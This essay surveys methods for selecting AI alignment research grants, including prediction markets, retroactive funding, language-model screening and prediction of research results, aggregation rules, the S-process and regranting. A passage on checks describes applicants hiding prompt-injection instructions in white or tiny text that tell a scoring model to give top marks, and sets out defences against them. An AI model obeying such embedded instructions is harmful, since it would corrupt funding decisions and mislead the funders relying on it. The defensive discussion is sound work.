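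A member of the council also objected that the council was a poor comparison for the traders. It normally studies detailed plans, but this time it saw little more than a list of names, and the member left some votes blank. Optimism answered that it had advised the council to follow its usual process. Either way, the trial compared traders with a committee that wasn't working at its best. The member suggested comparing the traders with a random draw instead, which would at least show whether they chose better than chance. An alignment funder should compare traders with both a committee and a random draw.

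### Betting on a judge's verdict

Alignment has no measure as simple as a count of deposits. A market can instead pay out based on a trusted person's opinion of the proposal.

Companies have used similar idea markets to look for new products. Soukhoroukova, Spann and Skiera (2012) studied one at a large technology company, where employees proposed ideas, filtered them and traded shares in those that remained. They concluded that such a market was a workable addition to the company's usual process, which is a weaker claim than that it finds better products. A company builds only a few of its ideas and never learns what the others would have earned, so the shares have to pay according to something other than earnings. If they pay according to the final price, traders do best by guessing what other traders will like, whereas paying according to an expert verdict gives traders a reason to think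 about the idea itself.

People in alignment have suggested a version that would stretch the time of a few respected researchers, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky or John Wentworth:

1. The funder opens a market on the score that the judge would give each proposal.
2. After trading closes, the judge reads a random sample of the proposals and scores them. Those markets pay out, and the funder cancels the rest.
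3. The funder backs the proposals with the highest prices, unless the judge vetoes one.

If the judge read a random 40 of the 800 proposals for two hours each, it would take 80 hours instead of 1,600. Random selection prevents the reasons for choosing a proposal from distorting prices. Traders would also get their results in weeks rather than years. But only one market in twenty would pay out, so the stakes would have to be twenty times as large as if the judge read everything.

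The software company Kleros tried something similar with real money and films in March 2026. In Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026), 113 people traded on how the company's technology chief, Clément Lesaege, would rate 16 films from 0 to 100. He then watched the three films with the highest prices, one drawn at random and one he picked himself.

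| Film | Market price | Lesaege's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *12 Angry Men* | 71 | 27 |
| *Alien* | 70 | 23 |
| *Bacurau* | 67 | 30 |
| *Demolition Man* (his own pick) | 61 | 76 |
| *Judge Dredd* (random) | 54 | 37 |

The traders' three favourites received the three lowest ratings. The market's average error was 32 points, which Kleros compares favourably with the 38 points of the film site Lesaege uses. However, guessing 50 for every film would have given an average error of only 22 points. ChatGPT, given Lesaege's past preferences, was off by 19.

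The result probably makes the traders look slightly worse than they are. Lesaege's ratings are percentiles among films he has rated, and he thinks he is more likely to remember and rate films he liked, which makes a high percentile harder to reach. The films with the highest prices are also the ones traders are most likely to have overrated, so watching the top three makes the market look worse than watching a random sample would. A funder will have the same problem, though, because it too will pick the proposals with the highest prices. Five films are too few to conclude much more.

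Even a market that predicted its judge perfectly would share the judge's blind spots. If the judge thinks control research is pointless, a trader who disagrees still makes money by pricing control proposals low. Applicants would soon learn to write for the judge too. Some supporters would count that as a benefit, since it would encourage the kind of work they think the field neglects.

Accuracy is also lost at each step. If prices correlate at 0.7 with the judge's scores, and the judge's scores correlate at 0.4 with the value of the research, then prices correlate with value at about 0.28, assuming that traders know nothing useful beyond the judge's opinion. That is close to the 0.3 used for a panel in earlier examples, and a market would take far fewer expert hours. The method could therefore be worth using if the judge is unusually good, but nobody has shown that any particular alignment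 researcher is that good a judge.

A fund could limit the damage by using three judges who disagree about the field and giving each a third of the grants, instead of averaging their scores. It could also try the idea without a market, by having grantmakers who know a judge's views predict the verdicts. They could practise on finished research, which the judge can score straight away. If their predictions are accurate, the fund doesn't need to attract traders.

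### Paying for results afterwards

Retroactive funding lets judges value work after it is finished, so they don't have to predict how it will turn out. Astral Codex Ten and Manifold tested this on small projects related to forecasting, promising to spend at least $20,000 on good results after about six months. Investors paid for 18 projects, hoping to sell their shares at a profit. Five judges valued each project, and the organisers offered the median value.

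One investor paid $300 for all of a project to teach rationality at the University of Maryland. The teacher had expected about 10 students and got 60, and the judges valued the project at $7,500, or 25 times the investment. All the other projects lost money at the median values. After the organisers raised their offers for two that they especially liked, three of the 18 were profitable.

Investors spent a total of $33,220 on projects that the judges valued at between $21,125 and $31,125. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that some of that spending was founders keeping shares in their own projects, and that outside investors spent about $26,000. On that count investors roughly broke even, which is about the result to hope for, since large profits would mean that the funder had overpaid.

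However, the investors were not especially good at choosing projects. They put the most money, $8,000, into subsidising markets on a real-money betting site, which the judges hadn't particularly wanted. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style page of market forecasts, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. He built it anyway with his own money, and the organisers valued it at $6,000, which would have made it the second most successful project in the trial. An ordinary grant could have covered his costs without anyone agreeing on the whole project's value. Scott Alexander, who runs the blog, gave the trial 4 out of 10.

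The judges also still had to guess, even after waiting for results. One project, a funding system for investigative journalism in India, was unfinished after six months. Marcus Abramovitch thought it was worth $50,000, but the other four judges gave it low values, and the median was $1,000. Alexander admitted that they had judged its prospects instead, with the usual doubts about strange and ambitious ideas, and offered to look at it again later. Alignment funders would face this problem constantly with methods meant for much more capable models.

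Investors may also back projects that could do serious harm, because they can't lose more than their original stake. A project that is equally likely to do great good or great damage looks like a good investment, since the funder pays well for the good outcome and nobody charges the investor for the bad one. A funder can refuse to buy anything that was too risky at the start, even if it turned out well, but it has to announce this rule in advance and keep to it when a popular success comes up for sale.

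Retroactive funding seems best suited to work whose value becomes clear quickly, such as a dataset, a software tool or a failed replication of a popular safety result. A fund could set aside a small part of its budget to buy such work once it is finished, including from people whose proposals it had rejected, which would give it some evidence about what its selection had missed.

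## Language models as predictors and screeners

Panels, applicants and traders must read proposals before judging them, and people read slowly. A language model can read 800 proposals in a day, for about $3 each, judging by the cost of FutureSearch's forecasts. Funders can use one for three jobs: checking whether applications are eligible and within scope, imitating the scores that reviewers would give, and predicting which ideas will work. A model that imitated reviewers perfectly would also copy their mistakes. Funders can compare only the predictions of results with what the research achieved.

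### Checking rules and imitating reviewers

*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested which faults language models detect by planting 42 kinds, such as an inflated budget or a project longer than the call allowed, in six real applications to EPSRC, Britain's funder for engineering and physical sciences. The models readily detected projects that no longer fitted the call, but mostly missed flaws in clarity. Reviewing one section at a time worked better than reading the whole application at once. A "council" of five personas, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, used much more computing power and did no better than a single reading.

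Experienced reviewers found the models' comments largely valid but too focused on compliance. Though a weakness in a reviewer, this focus is useful for checking eligibility, especially since a person can confirm in a minute that a project runs three months too long.

Imitating reviewers' scores is harder. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,267 applications to UKRI. The best results came from averaging ten scores per application from Google's Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model from 2025. These averages correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, which correlated with one another at 0.24. By the formulas used for panels, the model's correlation with the reviewers' consensus is about 0.39 (0.19 ÷ √0.24), compared with 0.49 for a single reviewer. The model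 was given only two sections of each application, so it might have done better with the rest.

More text doesn't always help, though. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes an earlier test of the same model on 142 Swedish medical applications from 1994. The model's scores had a correlation with expert scores of 0.33 when it read titles and summaries and 0.24 when it read everything. The sample is too small to show why.

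A correlation of 0.26 is enough for some uses. If scores are normally distributed, a funder that let such a model reject half of the pool would lose about 31% of the proposals that reviewers would have placed in the top 7.5%. Rejecting only the lowest tenth would lose about 3% of them but save only a tenth of the reading. The Spanish foundation la Caixa has people quickly check the proposals that its models mark as weak. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* describes a procedure of this kind, in which a proposal misses full review only if the model and two reviewers all judge it weak.

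### Four tests of predicting results

Machine learning is a good field for testing predictions because researchers score many methods on shared benchmarks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers. The ideas in each pair had the same goal, such as getting around a model's safety training, and the task was to predict which won on more benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

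In the two newer studies, models predicted the size of an effect. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Amazon and four universities, drew on 2,653 experiments, such as changes to how a small language model is trained. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each change would help, with or without records of earlier experiments. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), AI models proposed and carried out 288 ideas for changing solutions to eight old machine learning contests, and 269 of the ideas had usable results. Five leading models then predicted the new scores from the ideas and the code.

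| Study | Test set | Comparison | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wen and colleagues | 1,585 pairs | 52% right (GPT-4.1 without tuning) | 77% right |
| Mule and colleagues | 869 pairs | 61% right (GPT-5) | 77% right |
| Wang and colleagues | 598 changes | Rank correlation 0.51 (no records) | Rank correlation 0.77 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 269 changes | Correlation 0.36 (weakest model) | Correlation 0.70 |

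Bansal's best model, Claude Opus 5.5, also got the direction of the change right 82% of the time. It underestimated large effects, typically predicting a change of about 1.2 standard deviations when the true change was 2. Its performance varied a lot between tasks; it explained 94% of the variance in one contest but 39% in another.

Only Wen and colleagues compared a model with human experts. Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs, with five people judging each pair and spending about nine minutes per judgement. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the model was right on 29. The seven-pair gap could be chance, so this is weak evidence that the model beats experts, but it is better evidence that experts are bad at this task. Reviewers' first scores also predicted their later ones poorly in Si and colleagues' study of research ideas.

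### How far to trust the accuracy figures

Both studies of pairs showed the model each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted a prediction as right only if the model picked the better idea both times. This stops a model from scoring well by favouring whichever idea comes first. It also makes the score expected from chance depend on how consistent the model is. A model that picks at random each time will score 25% on average, while one that picks at random but sticks with the same idea when the order is swapped will average 50%.

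Wen and colleagues' conclusion that untuned models do no better than guessing may be too harsh. If GPT-4.1 had answered consistently on 80% of pairs, being right on 52% of all pairs would mean being right on 65% of the pairs it answered consistently.

Across the studies, information about past results helped more than a better model or more thinking. Wang and colleagues tried 13 models in one setting. The weakest model with records of past results had a rank correlation of 0.64, slightly better than the 0.62 of the strongest model without them. Ridge regression, a standard and much simpler statistical technique, averaged about 0.60 across the five settings with the same records, which beat the language model without records. A funder with good records should try ridge regression first.

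The studies disagree about how useful a model is without special preparation. In 2025 such models seemed hardly useful, while Bansal's results from October 2026 are quite good. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, and the task may explain some of it too, since Bansal's models could read the exact code and the three strongest did worse without it. Bansal and colleagues also asked for half of the ideas to be ones meant to worsen the score. Real applicants all hope to succeed, so their proposals would differ less, and the correlation would probably be lower, for the same reason that it falls on a shortlist.

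The two 77% figures also deserve some suspicion. If predictions and results follow a normal distribution, ordering 77% of random pairs correctly implies a correlation of about 0.75, more than twice the 0.3 assumed for a panel in earlier examples. But published papers mostly report methods that worked, and failed methods appear only as the ones those methods beat. Mule and colleagues also left out pairs with nearly equal scores.

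The fairest test used 33 pairs from Si and colleagues' unpublished projects, where the model could not have seen the results. Wen's system was right on 21 (63.6%). That would imply a correlation of about 0.41, which would still be very useful. However, a consistent guesser would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time.

### Turning pairs into a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model can turn pairwise predictions into the ranked list a funder needs. Suppose a language model compares three proposals, A, B and C, for detecting hidden goals in AI systems, judging each pair ten times, five times in each order. A beats B eight times, A beats C six times and B beats C seven times, so A has 14 wins, B has 9 and C has 7.

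These results don't quite fit together, because A does worse against C than against B, although B usually beats C. The method looks for strengths that would give each proposal as many expected wins as it actually had. For A, this means:

14 = 10 × *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*) + 10 × *A* ÷ (*A* + *C*)

where *A*, *B* and *C* are the strengths. A computer can solve this by starting every strength at 1 and repeatedly replacing each one with

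new strength = total wins ÷ sum over opponents of (comparisons ÷ (own strength + opponent's strength))

The first round gives strengths of 1.4 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.7 for C. After more rounds, they settle at a ratio of 2.70 to 1.33 to 1.

| Pair | Actual wins out of 10 | Wins expected from the strengths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 8 | 6.7 |
| A against C | 6 | 7.3 |
| B against C | 7 | 5.7 |

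Counting wins gives the same order here, because every proposal faced the same opponents equally often. Comparing every pair isn't practical for 800 proposals, which form 319,600 pairs. If each proposal is compared with only ten others, some will face stronger opponents, and the strengths correct for this. The strengths also predict the results of comparisons that weren't made. If A and C had never been compared, their results against B would imply that A beats C about 90% of the time.

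The ten answers for each pair come from the same model, so they measure how consistent it is, not how likely it is to be right. If it is wrong about B, all ten answers can be wrong. Mule and colleagues suggest using pairwise predictions to make shortlists, but they haven't yet tested how good those shortlists would be.

### Alignment ideas that no benchmark measures

Some alignment research produces scores that can be predicted. A funder could ask which of two methods will find more planted goals, or which defence will stop more attacks. Alignment was one of the five topics in Wen's test with human experts, although the test included only alignment methods that researchers had already scored on benchmarks.

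For other proposals, a model has no similar data to learn from. No leaderboard ranks theories of how AI systems form goals, and a list of past winners can't show whether control research is worthwhile. A model trained on today's results may also favour techniques that stop working on more capable systems.

Even a change in the kind of benchmark can make a trained predictor fail. Mule's 77% was for language tasks. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, none of the trained versions got more than 49% right. These pairs also came from newer papers, so the drop could be because the subjects were unfamiliar or because the models couldn't recall the results. Wang and colleagues had more success using records from one setting to predict results in another, which raised the average rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. But all five of their settings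 involved training small language models in broadly similar ways.

Funders also have to choose between proposals with different goals. In the two pairwise studies, the proposals in every pair shared a goal, but the Alignment Project had to compare economists' plans for rules on AI with attempts to make training more predictable. As with other forecasts, someone would still have to decide how valuable each outcome is.

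A funder could therefore limit predictions to groups of proposals with a common measure, and leave the choice between groups to people. It could also keep records of its projects, including those that failed. In one of Wang's settings, just 34 records raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. But those experiments all used the same test and had clear results. A funder that supports 60 unrelated projects a year will learn much more slowly unless it uses common milestones and shares its records with other funders.

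### What funders allow and what they have tried

UKRI wants to at least halve the time it takes to process grants by 2031. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI to smooth peer review* reports that applications had risen by more than 80% in seven years, while the number of grants had halved. Salmon (2026) explains in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* that people partly blame AI-written applications for this pressure, but researchers also have fewer opportunities to apply for.

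UKRI will start by having AI assess past applications and comparing its conclusions with the panels' decisions. This is a safe start because nobody can lose a grant over it, but it tests only whether the model reproduces the panels' decisions. Where the two disagree, UKRI would need to know how the projects turned out, including the rejected ones, to tell which was right.

In the summer of 2026, CRANE, a cybersecurity research network that UKRI supports, went much further and used an AI tool to reject half of the proposals in a funding call before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). The call, *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, offered about £580,000 in total, enough for 11 grants of the maximum £50,000. Academics objected, and ten days later Times Higher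 Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would look at all the applications again. CRANE's tool may have been more accurate than the models in Thelwall's study, but the network still had to repeat the review, which probably took more time than the tool had saved.

Reviewers for the European Research Council work under much stricter rules. ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids them from delegating any part of the evaluation to AI. They may not read an AI summary in place of the proposal, have AI draft a review, or ask it whether their review omits something important. These bans apply even if the model runs on the reviewer's own computer. Reviewers may use AI to polish their language or look up a topic, as long as they don't put any of the proposal into an outside tool.

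Confidentiality matters even more for sensitive alignment proposals, especially since some of the companies that sell the best models also fund grants. A funder can keep proposals private by running an open-weight (downloadable) model on its own machines, but this may reduce accuracy. In Bansal's tests, the two open-weight models had correlations of 0.36 and 0.42, compared with 0.62 to 0.70 for the three models that only their developers can run.

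Models can also help to find suitable reviewers, which doesn't require them to judge merit. Stafford's *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders* describes a trial at a 2025 conference with 441 submissions and 25 reviewers. The organisers matched people by keywords as usual. After the organisers had made their decisions, researchers used a language model to score how well each reviewer fitted each submission, and compared the scores with how suitable the reviewers had felt. The scores predicted how suitable reviewers felt, and no data left the conference. Stafford answers only "maybe" to the question of whether the model would have improved much on the human matching.

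### Checks to run before relying on a model

Leaked answers are the hardest problem to notice because they make a model look more accurate than it is. Mule's training and test ideas came from the same years, so Qwen3's training data may have included some of the results before the researchers began training it further. To avoid this, Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in each pair was newer than GPT-4.1's training data, and blocked recent papers from its searches. A funder that tests a model on old grants can compare its accuracy on projects that reported results before and after the model's training cut-off date. If accuracy falls sharply for the later projects, the model's earlier accuracy probably came from results in its training data. The funder should also save the model's predictions for the current round before any results exist.

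Models may favour polished writing, or writing that sounds like their own. The available evidence on predicting results is fairly reassuring. Paraphrasing hardly changed the answers of Mule's trained models, and Bansal's models weren't noticeably more optimistic about their own ideas. When Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, their system didn't become less accurate, although it slightly favoured longer ideas.

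Scores for whole proposals could be more vulnerable to style because they are so close together. In the largest call that Thelwall and colleagues studied, reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.83 points, compared with 0.25 for Gemma's. A bonus of 0.15 points for good style would lift an average proposal past almost a quarter of the pool. A funder can measure this bonus by having a different model rewrite 30 old proposals without changing the content, then scoring both versions.

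An applicant can also hide instructions to the model in white text or tiny print, for example telling it to give the proposal top marks. The simplest defence is to turn each page into an image, extract the visible text, and compare it with the text in the original file. Any words that appear only in the file need an explanation. An applicant could instead put instructions in plain view in a long appendix, so the funder should add such instructions to copies of 20 old proposals and see whether the model's scores rise. If they do, the model shouldn't reject or shortlist anyone without a human check.

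The most serious risk may be that one model's biases determine which research a whole field funds. If five funders each have a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a good but unusual proposal, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject it is about 1%. If they all follow the same model's recommendation, that chance is 40%.

The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal* gives an example of a language model and human experts rating a paper differently. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research, compared GPT-5.2 Pro with human evaluators on 55 economics and policy papers and found correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. On one paper about forest regeneration, the model seemed to raise most of the same criticisms as the experts, but it put the paper at the 87th percentile while they put it at the 50th. Either the model gave the faults less weight or, as The Unjournal suspects,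 the automatic comparison overstated how similar the criticisms were. Relying on the model is tempting because a set of human evaluations costs about $1,700, and The Unjournal thinks replacing some of the human work could cut this to about $400.

A funder can check whether a model systematically favours some research areas by comparing the share of proposals it favours in each area with the share human readers favour. If the model favours far fewer theory proposals than the readers do, for instance, someone should find out why before the model rejects any. It also helps to run a second model from another developer and have a person review the proposals on which the models disagree, though both models may have learned the same preferences from similar data. Alignment funders have an extra reason to use models from more than one developer, because some proposals would expose faults in those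 models or restrict what they can do.

A model's written explanation can't replace these checks. Mule and colleagues trained one version of their model to explain its choices, and it came to prefer an idea because it was "more recent", even when the descriptions had no dates. That version was also their most accurate on Wen's test set. A funder can instead run Thorne's test, planting known faults in old proposals and counting how many the model finds. The test should include some unaltered proposals to measure how often the model reports a fault when none was planted.

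### When AI agents propose the experiments

AI laboratories increasingly face the same problem as funders, because their AI agents can propose experiments much faster than the laboratories' computers can run them. Wang and colleagues simulated the choice of which experiments to run, using experiments whose results they already knew. In each of eight rounds, the model received 16 new candidates and could pick three, for a total of 24 picks. The best improvement it found was 15.8% larger with records from the same setting than with no records, and 11.6% larger with records from other settings.

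Laboratories are better placed than grantmakers to use such predictions. They get results in hours or days, they can measure every experiment the same way, and a wrongly rejected idea can return in the next round without harm to anyone's career. They can also test a few randomly chosen ideas to find out where the model's predictions are consistently wrong.

A model can learn to forecast gains in speed or accuracy from thousands of past runs, but it has far fewer records of whether a change made a system more honest or easier to oversee. If a laboratory allocates computing time across all experiments by predicted gain, safety work will tend to lose out because its benefits are harder to forecast. The laboratory can prevent this by reserving computing time for safety experiments and ranking them only against one another.

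## Combining judgements into a set of grants

A laboratory that sets aside computing time for safety experiments has made part of its decision before anyone scores an idea. Grant funders also need a rule for turning scores into decisions, and most of the funders described so far average the scores. When reviewers disagree about which research matters, using a different rule can change which proposals win, even if the scores stay the same.

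### Four rules and four results

Suppose five reviewers from different schools of alignment research score four proposals on a scale of 1 to 10. Proposal A is to test monitoring tools, B is to control AI agents that may be untrustworthy, C is to develop a theory of how AI systems form goals, and D is to filter training data.

| Reviewer's field | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 7 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
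| Interpretability | 7 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Theory | 6 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Evaluations | 7 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Training methods | 7 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| **Mean** | 6.8 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| **Median** | 7 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| **Highest** | 7 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

A fund with money for one grant would choose A if it ranked proposals by mean score, B if by median and C if by highest score. If each reviewer could guarantee one grant instead, three of them would pick B, the theorist would pick C and the training specialist would pick D. The fund would then make three grants, and A would get nothing, although it has the highest mean and is every reviewer's second choice.

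The mean makes the best use of the scores if all reviewers are trying to measure the same thing and differ only by chance. With an ICC of 0.26 for one reviewer and normally distributed errors, the mean of five scores has a reliability of 0.64, the median 0.55 and the highest score 0.44. The highest score is the least reliable because it often comes from the reviewer who most overrated the proposal.

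Like trimming, the median protects against one careless or dishonest score, but it can also give too little weight to a lone reviewer who is right. The one judge who valued Astral Codex Ten's Indian journalism project highly may have been such a reviewer.

Reviewers from different schools disagree for reasons other than chance. A funder who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should still take the mean, as long as the scores measure value, which they usually don't. If each extra point doubles a project's value, as on Wu and Dworkin's scale, the mean values are 115 for A, 209 for B, 212 for C and 78 for D. C goes from last place to first, even though the funder is still taking the mean. So part of the case for funding a project because one reviewer is enthusiastic about it is a case for a different scale. But a doubling scale makes the ranking sensitive to single scores.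 If the theorist had given C a 9, it would have come third.

A guaranteed pick, which science funders sometimes call a golden ticket, is harder to abuse by exaggerating because each reviewer has only one. Denmark's Villum Foundation, for example, has let each reviewer in one programme choose a proposal to fund, whatever their colleagues thought. The rule is workable, but there seems to be no published comparison of what those projects and the other winners achieved. Nearly all the evidence on how well panels predict results concerns average scores. It suggests that they predict results poorly, but nobody has shown that the other rules do better.

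A funder can at least find out how much the choice of rule matters by applying all four rules to last year's scores. If the four resulting lists share 55 of 60 grants, the choice matters little. If they share only 35, someone should reread the proposals that appear on some lists but not others.

### How the S-process divides a budget

The biggest use of enthusiasts' picks in AI safety is probably the *S-process* (S for "simulation") of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The description by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) comes down to five steps:

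1. Each evaluator, called a recommender, draws a curve for each application showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve normally falls as the applicant gets more money.
2. A program gives the recommenders turns. At each turn, one recommender's next slice of money goes wherever that person's own curves say it would do the most good.
3. The recommenders look at the simulated grants, vote on what to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting ends.
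4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to let each of them allocate another dollar.
5. The funder can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose two recommenders, Ines and Raj, are considering three applicants. The table shows how they value each successive $50,000.

| Applicant | Ines | Raj | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring tools | 10, 6, 2 | 5, 3, 1 | 7.5, 4.5, 1.5 |
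| Theory of goals | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 5 | 4.5, 4, 2.5 |
| Shared dataset | 7, 5, 1 | 6, 4, 1 | 6.5, 4.5, 1 |

The funder lets Ines allocate $150,000 and Raj $100,000. Ines starts with monitoring (10) and Raj with theory (9). Ines then funds the dataset (7) rather than more monitoring (6), Raj adds to theory (8), and Ines adds to monitoring (6). Monitoring and theory receive $100,000 each and the dataset receives $50,000.

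If the funder had followed the average curves, theory and the dataset would have swapped amounts, because Ines thinks the theory is worthless. If the funder had trusted Raj more and swapped the two budgets, theory would have received $150,000 and the others $50,000 each.

Recommenders can't gain influence by doubling all their numbers, because the program compares each person's curves only with that person's other curves. They can still free-ride on each other's spending. If Raj wants the monitoring project funded but expects Ines to pay for it, he can rate it low and spend his share on other projects. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, told Austin Chen of the grant platform Manifund in a 2026 conversation that this is one reason for the funder to decide last. The funder can read everyone's reasoning and send less money through anyone who seems to be gaming the process.

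Habryka's own platform, which uses the same process, also makes free-riding less profitable by splitting each project's cost among its funders. *Lightcone Commons* gives the example of one funder who would pay up to $100,000 for a project and another who would pay up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. If their budgets were $3 million and $1 million, the first would pay $75,000 of the shared amount and the second would pay $25,000, which brings the second funder's total to $75,000.

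### What the 2025 round funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve recommenders in three groups, or tracks, recommended $34.3 million. The organisers also included a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which allocated $3.6 million using the average of everyone's curves, so the average can be roughly compared with the enthusiasts.

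| Organisation | Three tracks | Synthetic mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,607,000 | $0 |
| Principles of Intelligent Behavior (PIBBSS) | $1,014,000 | $0 |
| FAR.AI | $243,000 | $676,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $325,000 | $431,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $381,000 | $402,000 |

The last three organisations received 42% of the synthetic mean's money. They may be applicants that many recommenders liked but few put first. Of the 88 recommendations on the list, 57 included nothing from the synthetic mean, and 30 drew all their money from a single track.

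These figures exaggerate the difference between the rules. By the time the synthetic mean allocated its later slices, the enthusiasts might have given an organisation so much that another dollar looked unhelpful, so a zero doesn't show that the average recommender disliked the organisation. The organisers could run a cleaner test with data they already have, by allocating the whole budget using the average curves and comparing the two lists of grants.

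The funder's trust in each recommender seems to have mattered at least as much as the formula. Although the process combines many people's opinions about projects, largely one person decides whose judgement to trust. The organisers had expected the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, with three recommenders each, to direct $2–4 million apiece, but the Freedom Track directed $14 million and the Fairness Track $1.8 million.

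The simulation also produces something close to the ranked reserve list that a funder needs when its budget may grow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) calculates where more money would go. An extra $5 million would include $780,000 for the biosecurity group SecureBio and $220,000 for METR, which tests AI models. An extra $15 million would include only $950,000 for SecureBio but $1.21 million for METR. The figures for $15 million are less certain, because the organisers had to extrapolate how Tallinn would divide the last $10 million among the recommenders.

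Drawing good curves takes time that recommenders don't have. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four rounds, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) that the 2026 round had over 200 applications and a nominal 30 hours per recommender, which is at most nine minutes per application. He regularly spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the load. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field. This saves time, but the organisers then need to make sure somebody reads the applications from unfashionable fields.

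The S-process lets a funder see which recommender is responsible for each grant, so in a few years Tallinn could compare how each recommender's grants turned out and reweight the recommenders. None of this shows that the S-process picks better research than a panel would.

### One accountable director

ARIA, the British funder of ambitious research, puts one person, the programme director, in charge of each programme. ARIA's leadership approves the programme after hearing from outside experts, whom ARIA describes as working at arm's length. The programme director then recommends projects with help from expert reviewers, and can choose a set that works well together even if some of the projects have mediocre scores.

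The director has to justify those choices internally. ARIA explains that directors with a real or perceived conflict of interest with an applicant can't see the proposal, and another director leads the evaluation. The same rules apply to its Safeguarded AI programme (ARIA). They would matter in any alignment fund, because the field is small enough for a good director to have worked with many of the applicants.

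Modest evidence supports letting officials depart from the scores. The grants that NIH staff chose despite poor scores did better than expected, but the staff started from a panel's ranking and mostly followed it. A director who thinks control research is pointless could exclude it from a whole programme, and having to justify decisions internally might not prevent this if the director's boss agrees. ARIA gets its variety mainly by having several directors. A fund with only one director lacks this protection, so it might give a fifth of the budget to a second person with different views.

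### Regranting

In *regranting*, a funder gives trusted individuals their own budgets and lets them choose grants without committee approval. It resembles the guaranteed pick, but regrantors can look for projects instead of waiting for applications. Manifund has run such a programme for AI safety since 2023. In 2025, its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, or about $154,000 each. For 2026, Manifund proposed starting budgets of about $100,000, with more for people who make exciting grants.

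Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible because most people know of a few good opportunities that nobody else has noticed, and a professional runs out of them. The argument implies that each grantmaker's budget should stay small.

Manifund's best example is the $143,000 that four regrantors gave in August 2023 to start the research group Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats the early grant like an investment and values it at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regranting programme had cost in total.

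That calculation relies on later funding, which is evidence that other funders were impressed, not that the research made AI safer. Some of the $160 million may reflect what Resolution brought to the merger, and another donor might have supported Timaeus in 2023 anyway. Manifund also chose its examples while raising money, so it had a reason to pick successes. A more convincing test would be to list every regrant from 2023 and have outsiders rate the results without knowing who made each grant.

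The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines regranting with its annual round. Trusted people called speculators approve early grants, which normally count towards the amount the fund later recommends. In 2025, about $7.7 million had been paid or promised this way. According to the fund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one of these grants. One speculator's approval is therefore usually enough for an application to pass the first cut.

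Lightcone Commons has a similar system. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project wins money in the next round, the first $10,000 refills the grantor's budget. This rewards people who find good projects early, but it also rewards guessing what the evaluators will like. A funder that wants regrantors to find what evaluators miss should instead refill some budgets based on how the projects turn out.

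### When variety beats the highest average

Suppose ten projects try to catch dangerous plans by reading a model's written reasoning. If models stop writing down what they plan, all ten fail. A panel that scores them one at a time may fund all ten.

Suppose ten funded projects share an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. Each project has a 60% chance of success if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. Each project then has a 30% chance overall, and the fund can expect three successes. Spreading the ten grants evenly over several independent assumptions with the same odds leaves the expected number of successes unchanged but greatly reduces the risk that every project fails.

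| Separate assumptions | Expected successes | Chance that nothing succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 3 | 7% |
| 10 | 3 | 3% |

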